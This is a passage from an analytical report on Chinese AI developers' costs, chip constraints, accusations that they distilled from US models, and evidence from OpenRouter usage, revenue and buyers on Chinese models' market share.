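Wages have little effect on the cost of a token, because machines do most of the work of serving. MiniMax spent $68.9 million on its staff in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its operating costs. That is roughly $240,000 a year per employee, including shares, which isn't especially low.

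### Weaker chips, and too few of them

US export controls leave Chinese developers with a choice between scarce Nvidia chips and weaker domestic ones. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's 910B offered as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, released in the same year. Its successor, the 910C, offered less than half as much per dollar as Nvidia's B200. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that matching one current Nvidia chip takes three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips for serving models and eight to ten for training them. By their calculations, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a training run the size of K3's, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish in five.

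Engineers can make up part of the difference. Z.ai reports serving models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It tripled their performance with custom software and claims that, for coding, they now offer value comparable to mainstream imported chips. The chips' limited memory still makes million-token texts difficult to process. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the chip shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but one that takes up engineers' time because they have to adapt models to domestic chips.

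Better software doesn't end the shortage of chips, however. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. China's Horinger data centre had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s in August 2026. The largest US data centre had reached about that level two years earlier and had grown to the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

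When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it acknowledged that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran V4 Pro. They estimate demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so DeepSeek could plausibly meet it with V4 Flash but not with V4 Pro.

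McGuire concludes that if DeepSeek can't serve many customers, "its price is irrelevant". That is true of DeepSeek's own service, but a US host with enough Nvidia chips can sell V4 Pro to customers DeepSeek can't supply.

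## Evidence on distillation from US models

Distillation from US models may account for some of Chinese developers' low training costs. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer pays for those outputs but not for the research, failed experiments and human experts behind them, which the teacher's developer has already paid for. A low training cost therefore doesn't by itself show that the student's developer has better methods.

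There is good evidence that Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models, but much less evidence of how much they save by doing so.

### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

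In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

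On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They said distillation made training a frontier model faster and cheaper, but didn't say by how much in their summary. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

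The agencies' list of US models that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 only weakly supports that last claim. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, but the list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out between February and August 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the training run that the figure describes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used for that run.

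### China's replies

China's commerce ministry said the claims about K3 "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short time between the US and Chinese releases, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, but said she had not read the agencies' reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

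The commerce ministry denied the accusations and also defended distillation, and its defence would hold even if the accusations were true. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on research papers in which its staff described using OpenAI's models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

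### Papers, logs and style

Some of the clearest evidence of distillation from US models comes from Chinese papers in which researchers describe doing it themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for small Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. These projects were small, though, and don't show how any company trained its best model.

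Account logs can show who sent requests, how many, when and on what subjects. Anthropic matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests to that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

Anthropic published totals and a description of its evidence, but not the logs. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Even complete logs would show only Claude's answers, not how many of them MiniMax used for training. Some requests may also have been normal work, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Anthropic's coding assistant to write its own software.

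Similar style is weaker evidence, because AI-written text is all over the internet and a model can pick up another's style from ordinary web pages. Researchers can group models into a kind of family tree by the words and phrases they overuse. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude, which could have the same cause.

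Neither logs nor style can show how much ability a company gained or how much compute it saved.

### Did Fable help to train Kimi K3?

Moonshot had little time to learn from Fable, about a month at most, before it released K3. Anthropic released Fable in June, according to *White House accuses Moonshot K3 of distilling Anthropic Fable* (Nusca, 2026), and K3 came out on 16 July. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that US export controls kept Fable offline for more than two weeks between the two releases.

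Nathan Lambert, who works on the US open model Olmo 3, concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 (*How distillation is used today*). Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but falls far short of fully explaining it. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot before Fable existed, so the evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable specifically.

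Mowshowitz also points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's ability index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, and that K3's large size explains many of its gains. K3 therefore made no unusual jump that would need to be explained by distillation from Fable, although distillation from older US models may have raised the trend.

### What the data would have cost

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies this range to all four companies and prices every token at $25 per million, the output price of Claude Opus 4.6. This probably overstates the bill because some tokens would have been input, which is cheaper.

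| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $0.04–0.09 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $3.3–8.1 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $7–18 million |

MiniMax's data would have cost 2% to 6% of the $141 million it spent on research compute in the year to September 2025, so including the price of data raises a training bill only modestly. Osmonbekov reports that the US agencies said the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions", but that phrase refers to the value of the capabilities rather than the cost of the data.

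Distillation mainly saves a company the cost of producing equally good training data without a teacher model. US laboratories pay experts in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars from it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes this as US laboratories distilling from humans while Chinese ones distil from US models. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts instead, but Beren says that using US models is much cheaper and gives much of the quality.

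Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make any real difference to V4, but that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's set of worked examples contained only 20 billion tokens.

### How much a student can learn

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Experiments can't settle which account is right, but they show how much the gain from distillation varies.

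*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%, so most of the gain came from the written reasoning. On the harder MATH test, the model scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions.

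Distillation may not improve a student model that is already capable. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on a set of MATH problems before distillation from a newer Qwen model with twice as many parameters, and 67.8% afterwards. The student and teacher came from the same family, so the teacher's outputs may have added little new information. Distilling Claude into a large Chinese model differs greatly from either experiment.

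In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, slightly better than Qwen3-235B. The larger model reportedly needed nearly 60,000 times as much training compute.

That ratio must leave out both the small model's own pre-training and the training of R1. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a 60,000th of that is 8 × 10¹⁹. By the rule of thumb used earlier (6 × parameters × tokens), this is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer than 2 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion.

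### Can distillation and talent replace compute?

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen models. Epoch AI found that this reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on the GPQA science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

The savings are smaller across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for that case. OpenAI's mini models appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can produce several-fold savings, but probably not tenfold.

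A threefold saving from learning from US models would explain most of the apparent Chinese advantage in training. After allowing for general progress, a factor of about 3.5 to 5.3 remained unexplained, and this saving would leave only 1.2 to 1.8 for better Chinese methods to explain. Overestimates of US training compute could explain just as much. If both effects were threefold, Chinese methods would be less efficient than US ones.

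Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies gain much of an advantage by hiring talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Researchers also move in both directions and take ideas with them.

Ideas can spread without anyone changing jobs. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a similar model from limited public information. It scored 80% compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, using perhaps half the compute. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how, clearly saves a follower money, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute.

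### What distillation doesn't save

Beren and Lambert both argue that distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, by giving a model examples of good reasoning to imitate. The larger gains then come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and another model's answers can't replace them.

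DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without examples to imitate, although Beren notes that this was less efficient. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so access to the newest Claude may be less useful than it seems.

US developers also distil models. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Lambert thinks this is largely why Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus. Beren's employer, the US company Zyphra, also prefers learning from models to paying human experts. A US company that distils its own model has also paid to train the teacher model, but the cost of the small model's training run excludes that expense. If OpenAI published the cost of GPT-5-mini's training run, the figure would therefore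 leave out the teacher's cost, much as a Chinese company's figure does.

Distillation also doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token whether or not Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. The savings from compressed attention and small caches don't depend on where the training data came from.

Distillation can lower serving costs indirectly, by making a smaller model good enough for the job. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 needs about 38% as much arithmetic per token as R1, and scored 70% on the AIME, compared with 80% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%.

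If distillation reduces a company's research costs, the company could also charge less. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, so their research was expensive regardless of what they learned from US models.

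## Usage, revenue and buyers' reports as evidence about market share

Chinese models process more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace whose figures appear in many news reports about AI competition. In September 2026, they accounted for 30% of customer spending there. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers can switch models more easily than most AI users, so neither figure measures the Chinese share of the whole market.

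### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter is a private company that gives software developers a single way to call hundreds of models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenRouter can send a request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest, and try another model if the first choice fails. A developer who wants to move from Claude to DeepSeek needs to do little more than change the model's name. OpenRouter is therefore useful for studying what buyers do when switching is easy, but a poor guide to large companies with long contracts.

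OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, counting input and output together. It warns that these rankings measure neither users nor spending, and it leaves out requests that customers keep private. The rankings also miss usage that doesn't go through OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on companies' own hardware, and consumer apps. For example, the rankings don't count use through a ChatGPT subscription or a company's direct contract with Anthropic.

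This missing use is far larger than the use that passes through OpenRouter. According to Yang, OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and Google's Gemini handled about 14 trillion a day through its API in the last quarter of that year. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion in one week in late November, or about one trillion a day.

Use inside China is larger still. The head of China's National Data Administration put it at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, about 36 times OpenRouter's daily volume soon afterwards. The internet company ByteDance said its Doubao model alone handled over 120 trillion. Yang attributes much of this use to generated video, because a single video can take tens of millions of tokens.

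### Chinese models' share of tokens

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Their share had fallen by November 2025, when all Chinese models together accounted for 19% and only one, MiniMax M2, was among the nine most used.

In March 2026, Chinese models overtook US ones in the weekly rankings. In the week to 6 December, the Chinese models in the top ten alone processed 57.6% of all tokens, according to 第一财经's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026).

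The table below gives six weeks from 2026, in trillions of tokens. The April row comes from Yang, the July row from 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), the September row from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October row from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The last two rows come from Yicai Global and 第一财经. The final column is the total minus the two columns before it.

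| Week | All tokens | Chinese models | US models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 (48%) | 3.03 (11%) | 11.01 (41%) |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 (57%) | 2.34 (4%) | 22.7 (39%) |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) | 44.0 (35%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 (50%) | 18.97 (11%) | 66.3 (39%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 (53%) | 19.21 (9%) | 79.6 (38%) |
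| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.43 (58%) | 21.26 (9%) | 78.3 (33%) |

In the April week, the Chinese and US figures add up to only 16 of the 27 trillion tokens. Models from other countries can't plausibly account for all of the other 11 trillion. The gap is probably there because OpenRouter's chart names only the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others". The 3.03 trillion therefore covers only the US models in the top nine.

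If US models had accounted for the whole remainder in April, they would have processed 14.04 trillion tokens, more than the 12.96 trillion of the listed Chinese models, so the April figures alone don't prove that Chinese models were ahead. By December, Chinese models led however the remainder is divided, because US models would have processed at most 99.6 trillion tokens, compared with 135.43 trillion for the listed Chinese models.

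The July week shows how misleading the US column can be. US use apparently fell by 68% in a week, while OpenRouter's total fell by only 7%. Claude had dropped off the list, leaving only one US model, so most of Claude's tokens were probably counted under "Others" instead. The headline still reported that China led by 14.1 times.

In a fuller count for September from the brokerage CLSA, reported in 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), leading Chinese developers had 65% of tokens and leading US developers had 31%. In the rankings for one week of that month, the shares were 48% and 17%. The Chinese lead in September was therefore about two to one, rather than the nearly three to one shown in the rankings.

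The lead has been interrupted. 第一财经 counts 32 consecutive weeks up to 6 December, so that run began in the week ending 3 May. Yang had already counted five consecutive weeks up to 5 April, so US models must have regained the top position at least once later that month.

DeepSeek accounts for most of the recent Chinese total. In the week to 6 December, its V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 85.9 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Use can also shift quickly. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December shows a 65% fall for Tencent's Hy4 flash. *Demand for LLMs* found that a few models and a few apps dominate the platform, so one large app can visibly move a country's share by changing its default model.

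### Why tokens overstate the use of wordy models

A model that needs more tokens for the same work gets a larger share of the token count. Suppose models A and B each complete 100 tasks, but B uses three times as many tokens as A, at one sixth of the price per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Tokens | 100 million (25%) | 300 million (75%) |
| Price per million | $6 | $1 |
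| Revenue | $600 (67%) | $300 (33%) |

The two models complete the same number of tasks, but B accounts for three quarters of the tokens and A for two thirds of the revenue. A newspaper could therefore use accurate figures to call either model the market leader.

OpenRouter's own data show a similar pattern. In the same December week that Chinese models had at least 57.6% of tokens, four US companies received 46.9% of text requests and four Chinese companies received 43.9%, according to 第一财经. DeepSeek's two leading models had 42.2% of tokens, while all its models had 30.6% of requests. That works out to about 40,000 tokens per request for DeepSeek and 24,000 for other companies' models.

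Customers may be using DeepSeek's models for agent work, where each request carries a long history, so the models aren't necessarily wordier by that much. One agent task can also take dozens of requests, so the number of requests doesn't show how many tasks were finished.

US companies have a much clearer lead in spending. By CLSA's figures, Chinese models' share of spending rose from 6% in January to 30% in September, with US models accounting for the rest. OpenRouter's customers were spending at a rate of about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $0.20 per million tokens in late September. Applying CLSA's shares gives an average of $0.09 per million tokens for Chinese models and $0.45 for US ones.

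The ranking of companies changes too. In the week to 27 September, Anthropic had 28% of spending and OpenAI had 27%. Z.ai was the leading Chinese developer with 10.5%, ahead of DeepSeek with 7.1%.

US developers lost share on OpenRouter even though use of their models and spending on them grew. CLSA reports that token use of Chinese models grew 67-fold during the year and spending on them 27-fold. Combined with the changes in share, these figures imply that token use of US models grew about elevenfold and spending on them about fourfold. Much of the Chinese growth must therefore have come from new use rather than from customers abandoning US models. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own income per token has fallen by about 60% since March, despite the growth in tokens.

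### Company revenue, downloads and surveys

The Chinese companies that publish accounts are growing fast from a small base. Z.ai's revenue rose 132% to $107 million in 2025, while its loss rose to $694 million, according to Chan and O'Brien. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 40 times the combined revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax in the first half of that year. Investors may have funded part of that spending, so it isn't a direct measure of Anthropic's revenue, but the gap is too wide for OpenRouter's token counts to accurately reflect the industry's sales.

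Downloads are even weaker evidence of revenue. Chinese models were the most-downloaded open-weight models by late 2025. Most of them have permissive licences, so a company can run one on its own chips or rent it from a US host without paying the developer. Airbnb, for example, told Gordon that it runs its Chinese models through "approved U.S.-based service providers". Alibaba may therefore receive nothing when Airbnb's customers use Qwen, although the host is paid.

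A download also doesn't show whether or how much anyone used the model, since a single copy may serve a million customers or sit on a student's laptop. Developers still get benefits from popular weights, such as a reputation, outside improvements and customers for their paid services. CLSA also sees sales through large US clouds as a possible source of income, and is watching how GLM-5.3 does on Amazon's cloud.

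App downloads are different because they can lead to subscriptions. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, triple the number from the week before. About 86,000 of those downloads were in the United States. Moonshot then had to suspend new subscriptions because it was near capacity, so it couldn't turn all of that interest into revenue.

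Surveys can include companies that don't use OpenRouter. The research firm IDC asked 260 decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees about Chinese models. According to The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs*, 47% reported using them for at least one purpose and 20% reported extensive use. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Ambiguity in the answers is a larger source of uncertainty, because one team testing Qwen on customer emails would count as use. The 20% figure is more informative, and it is far below the 57% of tokens that Chinese models had among US firms on OpenRouter in one July week.

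华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that the share had risen to 57% from under 10% in early 2025, tripling since mid-January 2026. This is consistent with IDC's result because IDC counted companies and OpenRouter counted tokens, and a startup that runs coding agents all day can use more tokens than a large insurer.

### What buyers say they save

Lindy.ai is a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars. Its head, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company's Anthropic bill had become larger than the payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June, Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which Crivello called "10x cheaper".

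A tenfold saving is large, but smaller than the price lists suggested. At June's prices, the sample job from the section on list prices cost about 25 times as much on Anthropic's Opus as on V4 Pro. Extra tokens, a more expensive host, or Lindy's use of cheaper Claude models alongside Opus could explain the difference. *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports a gap closer to the one in list prices, with an hour of coding costing $10 with Claude and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

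Other buyers decided that they didn't need the best model. Curt Meinhold, who founded the digital legacy company LilyList, uses DeepSeek to look for sales leads. "We just don't need it, we need something good enough," he told Chan and O'Brien, referring to Anthropic's strongest models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release. He said it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable, so his stated reason was speed, not cost.

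Larger companies mostly describe using Chinese models for some of their work and other models for the rest. Gordon reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level" coding work. Airbnb's customer service agent uses 13 models, including Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

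The nearest thing to a general estimate comes from Larridin's co-founder, Ameya Kanitkar, who told Osmonbekov that GLM 5.2 and two Kimi models handled around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models. If every task cost the same, a company that sent those tasks to Chinese models and the rest to US ones would cut its bill by 60%. If the hardest quarter of tasks made up half of the original bill, the company would save 40%. Both figures are in the range of what Coinbase reported.

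Larridin's estimate doesn't include a cost per solved task, because "reasonably well" isn't a success rate. It also leaves out which US models the Chinese ones replaced. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna matched GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis' index at a lower cost, so some of these companies might have saved as much by moving to a cheaper US model.

These buyers are not a random sample, because reporters writing about switches to Chinese models look for companies that switched. A firm that tried DeepSeek for a week and went back to Claude is unlikely to be reported, while executives who cut costs have good reason to publicize it. Other firms keep quiet about using Chinese models because they fear political trouble. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate the typical saving and understate how many companies have tried these models. Larridin avoids some of this bias by tracking its clients'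 work, but companies that pay for AI measurement may be unusually careful about cost.

### Why a cheaper model may not win customers

Some buyers rule out Chinese models because of their country of origin, regardless of price. The US government has put Alibaba and Baidu on a list of companies that it accuses of aiding the Chinese military, which bars the Defense Department from contracting with them. Congress has questioned Airbnb and the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, about their use of Chinese models. According to The Daily Upside, Gartner analyst Igor Marchal told clients that being open about using a Chinese model in the US market triggers "at best, suspicion".

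Running a Chinese model on US servers addresses the fear that data will reach China, as OpenRouter's Adam Swick points out, but it doesn't always satisfy a company's legal department. Nathan Lambert argued in 2025 that people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines, simply because the models come from China. US developers also offer business customers protection against copyright claims, which a cautious company may value more than a lower price.

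The code change needed to switch models is trivial, but a company that depends on a model also has to test the new one on its own work, rewrite prompts and watch for new kinds of failure. A company that spends $1,000 a month on tokens can't justify a month of an engineer's time to save $800 a month unless it expects to keep the new model for a year or more.

Errors can cost far more than tokens. Suppose a US model costs $1 per task and a Chinese one $0.20, but the Chinese model makes an unnoticed mistake in three more tasks out of every 100. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the extra mistakes cost $1.50 per task, and the company loses $0.70 per task by switching. If each mistake costs $5 to fix, the company gains $0.65 per task. This is one reason buyers start with routine work.

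Finally, a seller can't gain customers if it lacks the chips to serve them, as Moonshot found in July. When other companies host Moonshot's models, their sales add to the Chinese models' share but not to Moonshot's revenue.

### Why share can grow without a lower cost per task

Some buyers choose Chinese models for reasons other than price. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can adapt the model and keep using it whatever the developer or a government later decides. Losing access became a practical concern in June, when US export controls took Claude Fable offline. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls took effect and told customers that access to AI shouldn't be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules".

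Privacy is another reason. With a local model "everything will stay in that computer", Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026). He estimated that the hardware costs around $30,000, so a company with a small token bill can pay more per task for a local model than for a US model, but may still prefer the local one.

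Routing, which means sending each piece of work to a suitable model, also raises the Chinese share. Swick describes a common pattern in which a strong model plans a job and cheaper models carry out the steps. If the planning takes 10,000 tokens and the steps take 90,000, the cheaper models account for 90% of the tokens in a job they couldn't have organised alone. Chinese models can gain a lot of share this way even if they are more expensive on difficult tasks or can't do them at all.

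### How the explanations of 2025 held up

In late 2025, there seemed to be more than enough reasons for Chinese models' low use outside China. The models might really have been closer to twelve months behind US models than the three that benchmarks suggested, and the extra tokens they used offset much of their discount. Running a model privately made sense only for companies with a lot of work or very simple work. The chip shortage made Chinese chat services slow. Even without these problems, legal worries, politics and weak brands would have kept many companies away. On this account, low use would continue as long as the chip shortage lasted.

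On OpenRouter, that prediction failed within about four months. Nearly all the barriers remained, so they can't have been as strong as they looked, at least for developers who can change models in a minute. Better models and the growth of agent work probably mattered more than expected. An agent may send millions of tokens a day, enough for the price to matter to a small company.

Other evidence fits the explanation better. US developers still receive most of the money even on OpenRouter, political pressure on buyers has increased, and a lack of capacity limited Moonshot when demand rose. The evidence from large companies is mixed. IDC found that 20% use Chinese models extensively, which is too many to call the models mostly unused, but the other 80% use them lightly or not at all. There is no comparable 2026 figure for ordinary chatbot users outside China, among whom use of Chinese models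 was probably well under 10% in 2025.

### Does a lower price cause the growth?

A rising share alongside low prices doesn't show that the prices caused the rise. Two analyses of OpenRouter's data reach nearly opposite conclusions about how strongly price affects use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, halving a model's price would increase its use by about 3% to 5%. CLSA, by contrast, concluded that demand responds very strongly to price.

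The first result is probably too low, because it compares different models. Expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off. The near-flat line in *State of AI* combines the effects of price and quality, so it doesn't show what would happen if DeepSeek halved its price and changed nothing else.

CLSA's figures don't support its conclusion very well. Dividing each country's share of spending by its share of tokens gives the relative price that customers paid. Chinese tokens cost about a fifth as much as US tokens in both January and September, yet the Chinese share of tokens tripled over that period. Customers may have been slow to react to the existing discount, or they may have reacted to better models at the same discount.

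Comparing DeepSeek's use before and after its price changes gives conflicting results. According to Zhou, its share of token use jumped from under 1% to 17% in May, just after the 75% price cut. But DeepSeek had released V4 only weeks earlier, so the new model may explain the increase. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, and its use kept growing, this time helped by V4.1 Flash.

In late October, a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens in a week. It then dropped out of OpenRouter's daily top ten as the paid version entered, and by early December the paid version was processing 4.64 trillion a week. Use apparently fell by almost two thirds when customers had to pay. But going from free to paid is an unusual price change, because it drives away users who were only experimenting.

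Price alone doesn't determine usage, even among the cheapest models. GPT-6 Luna costs about as much as V4.1 Flash does off-peak, yet in the month to 7 December OpenRouter recorded 32.9 trillion tokens for Luna and 326 trillion for V4.1 Flash 1017. Quality, habit, open weights and longer requests could each explain part of that tenfold difference.

To isolate the effect of price on use, a researcher needs a model whose price changes while the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July is a good candidate. A researcher could compare Luna's daily use before and after the cut with the use of models whose prices didn't change. The comparison should exclude Luna's closest rivals, because customers switching from them to Luna would make the effect look larger than it was. It would also have to allow for DeepSeek's release of a new V4 Flash the next day.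 OpenRouter could run a cleaner test by giving randomly chosen customers a discount on one model and counting how many more tasks they sent to it. No published study appears to have done either for Chinese and US models.
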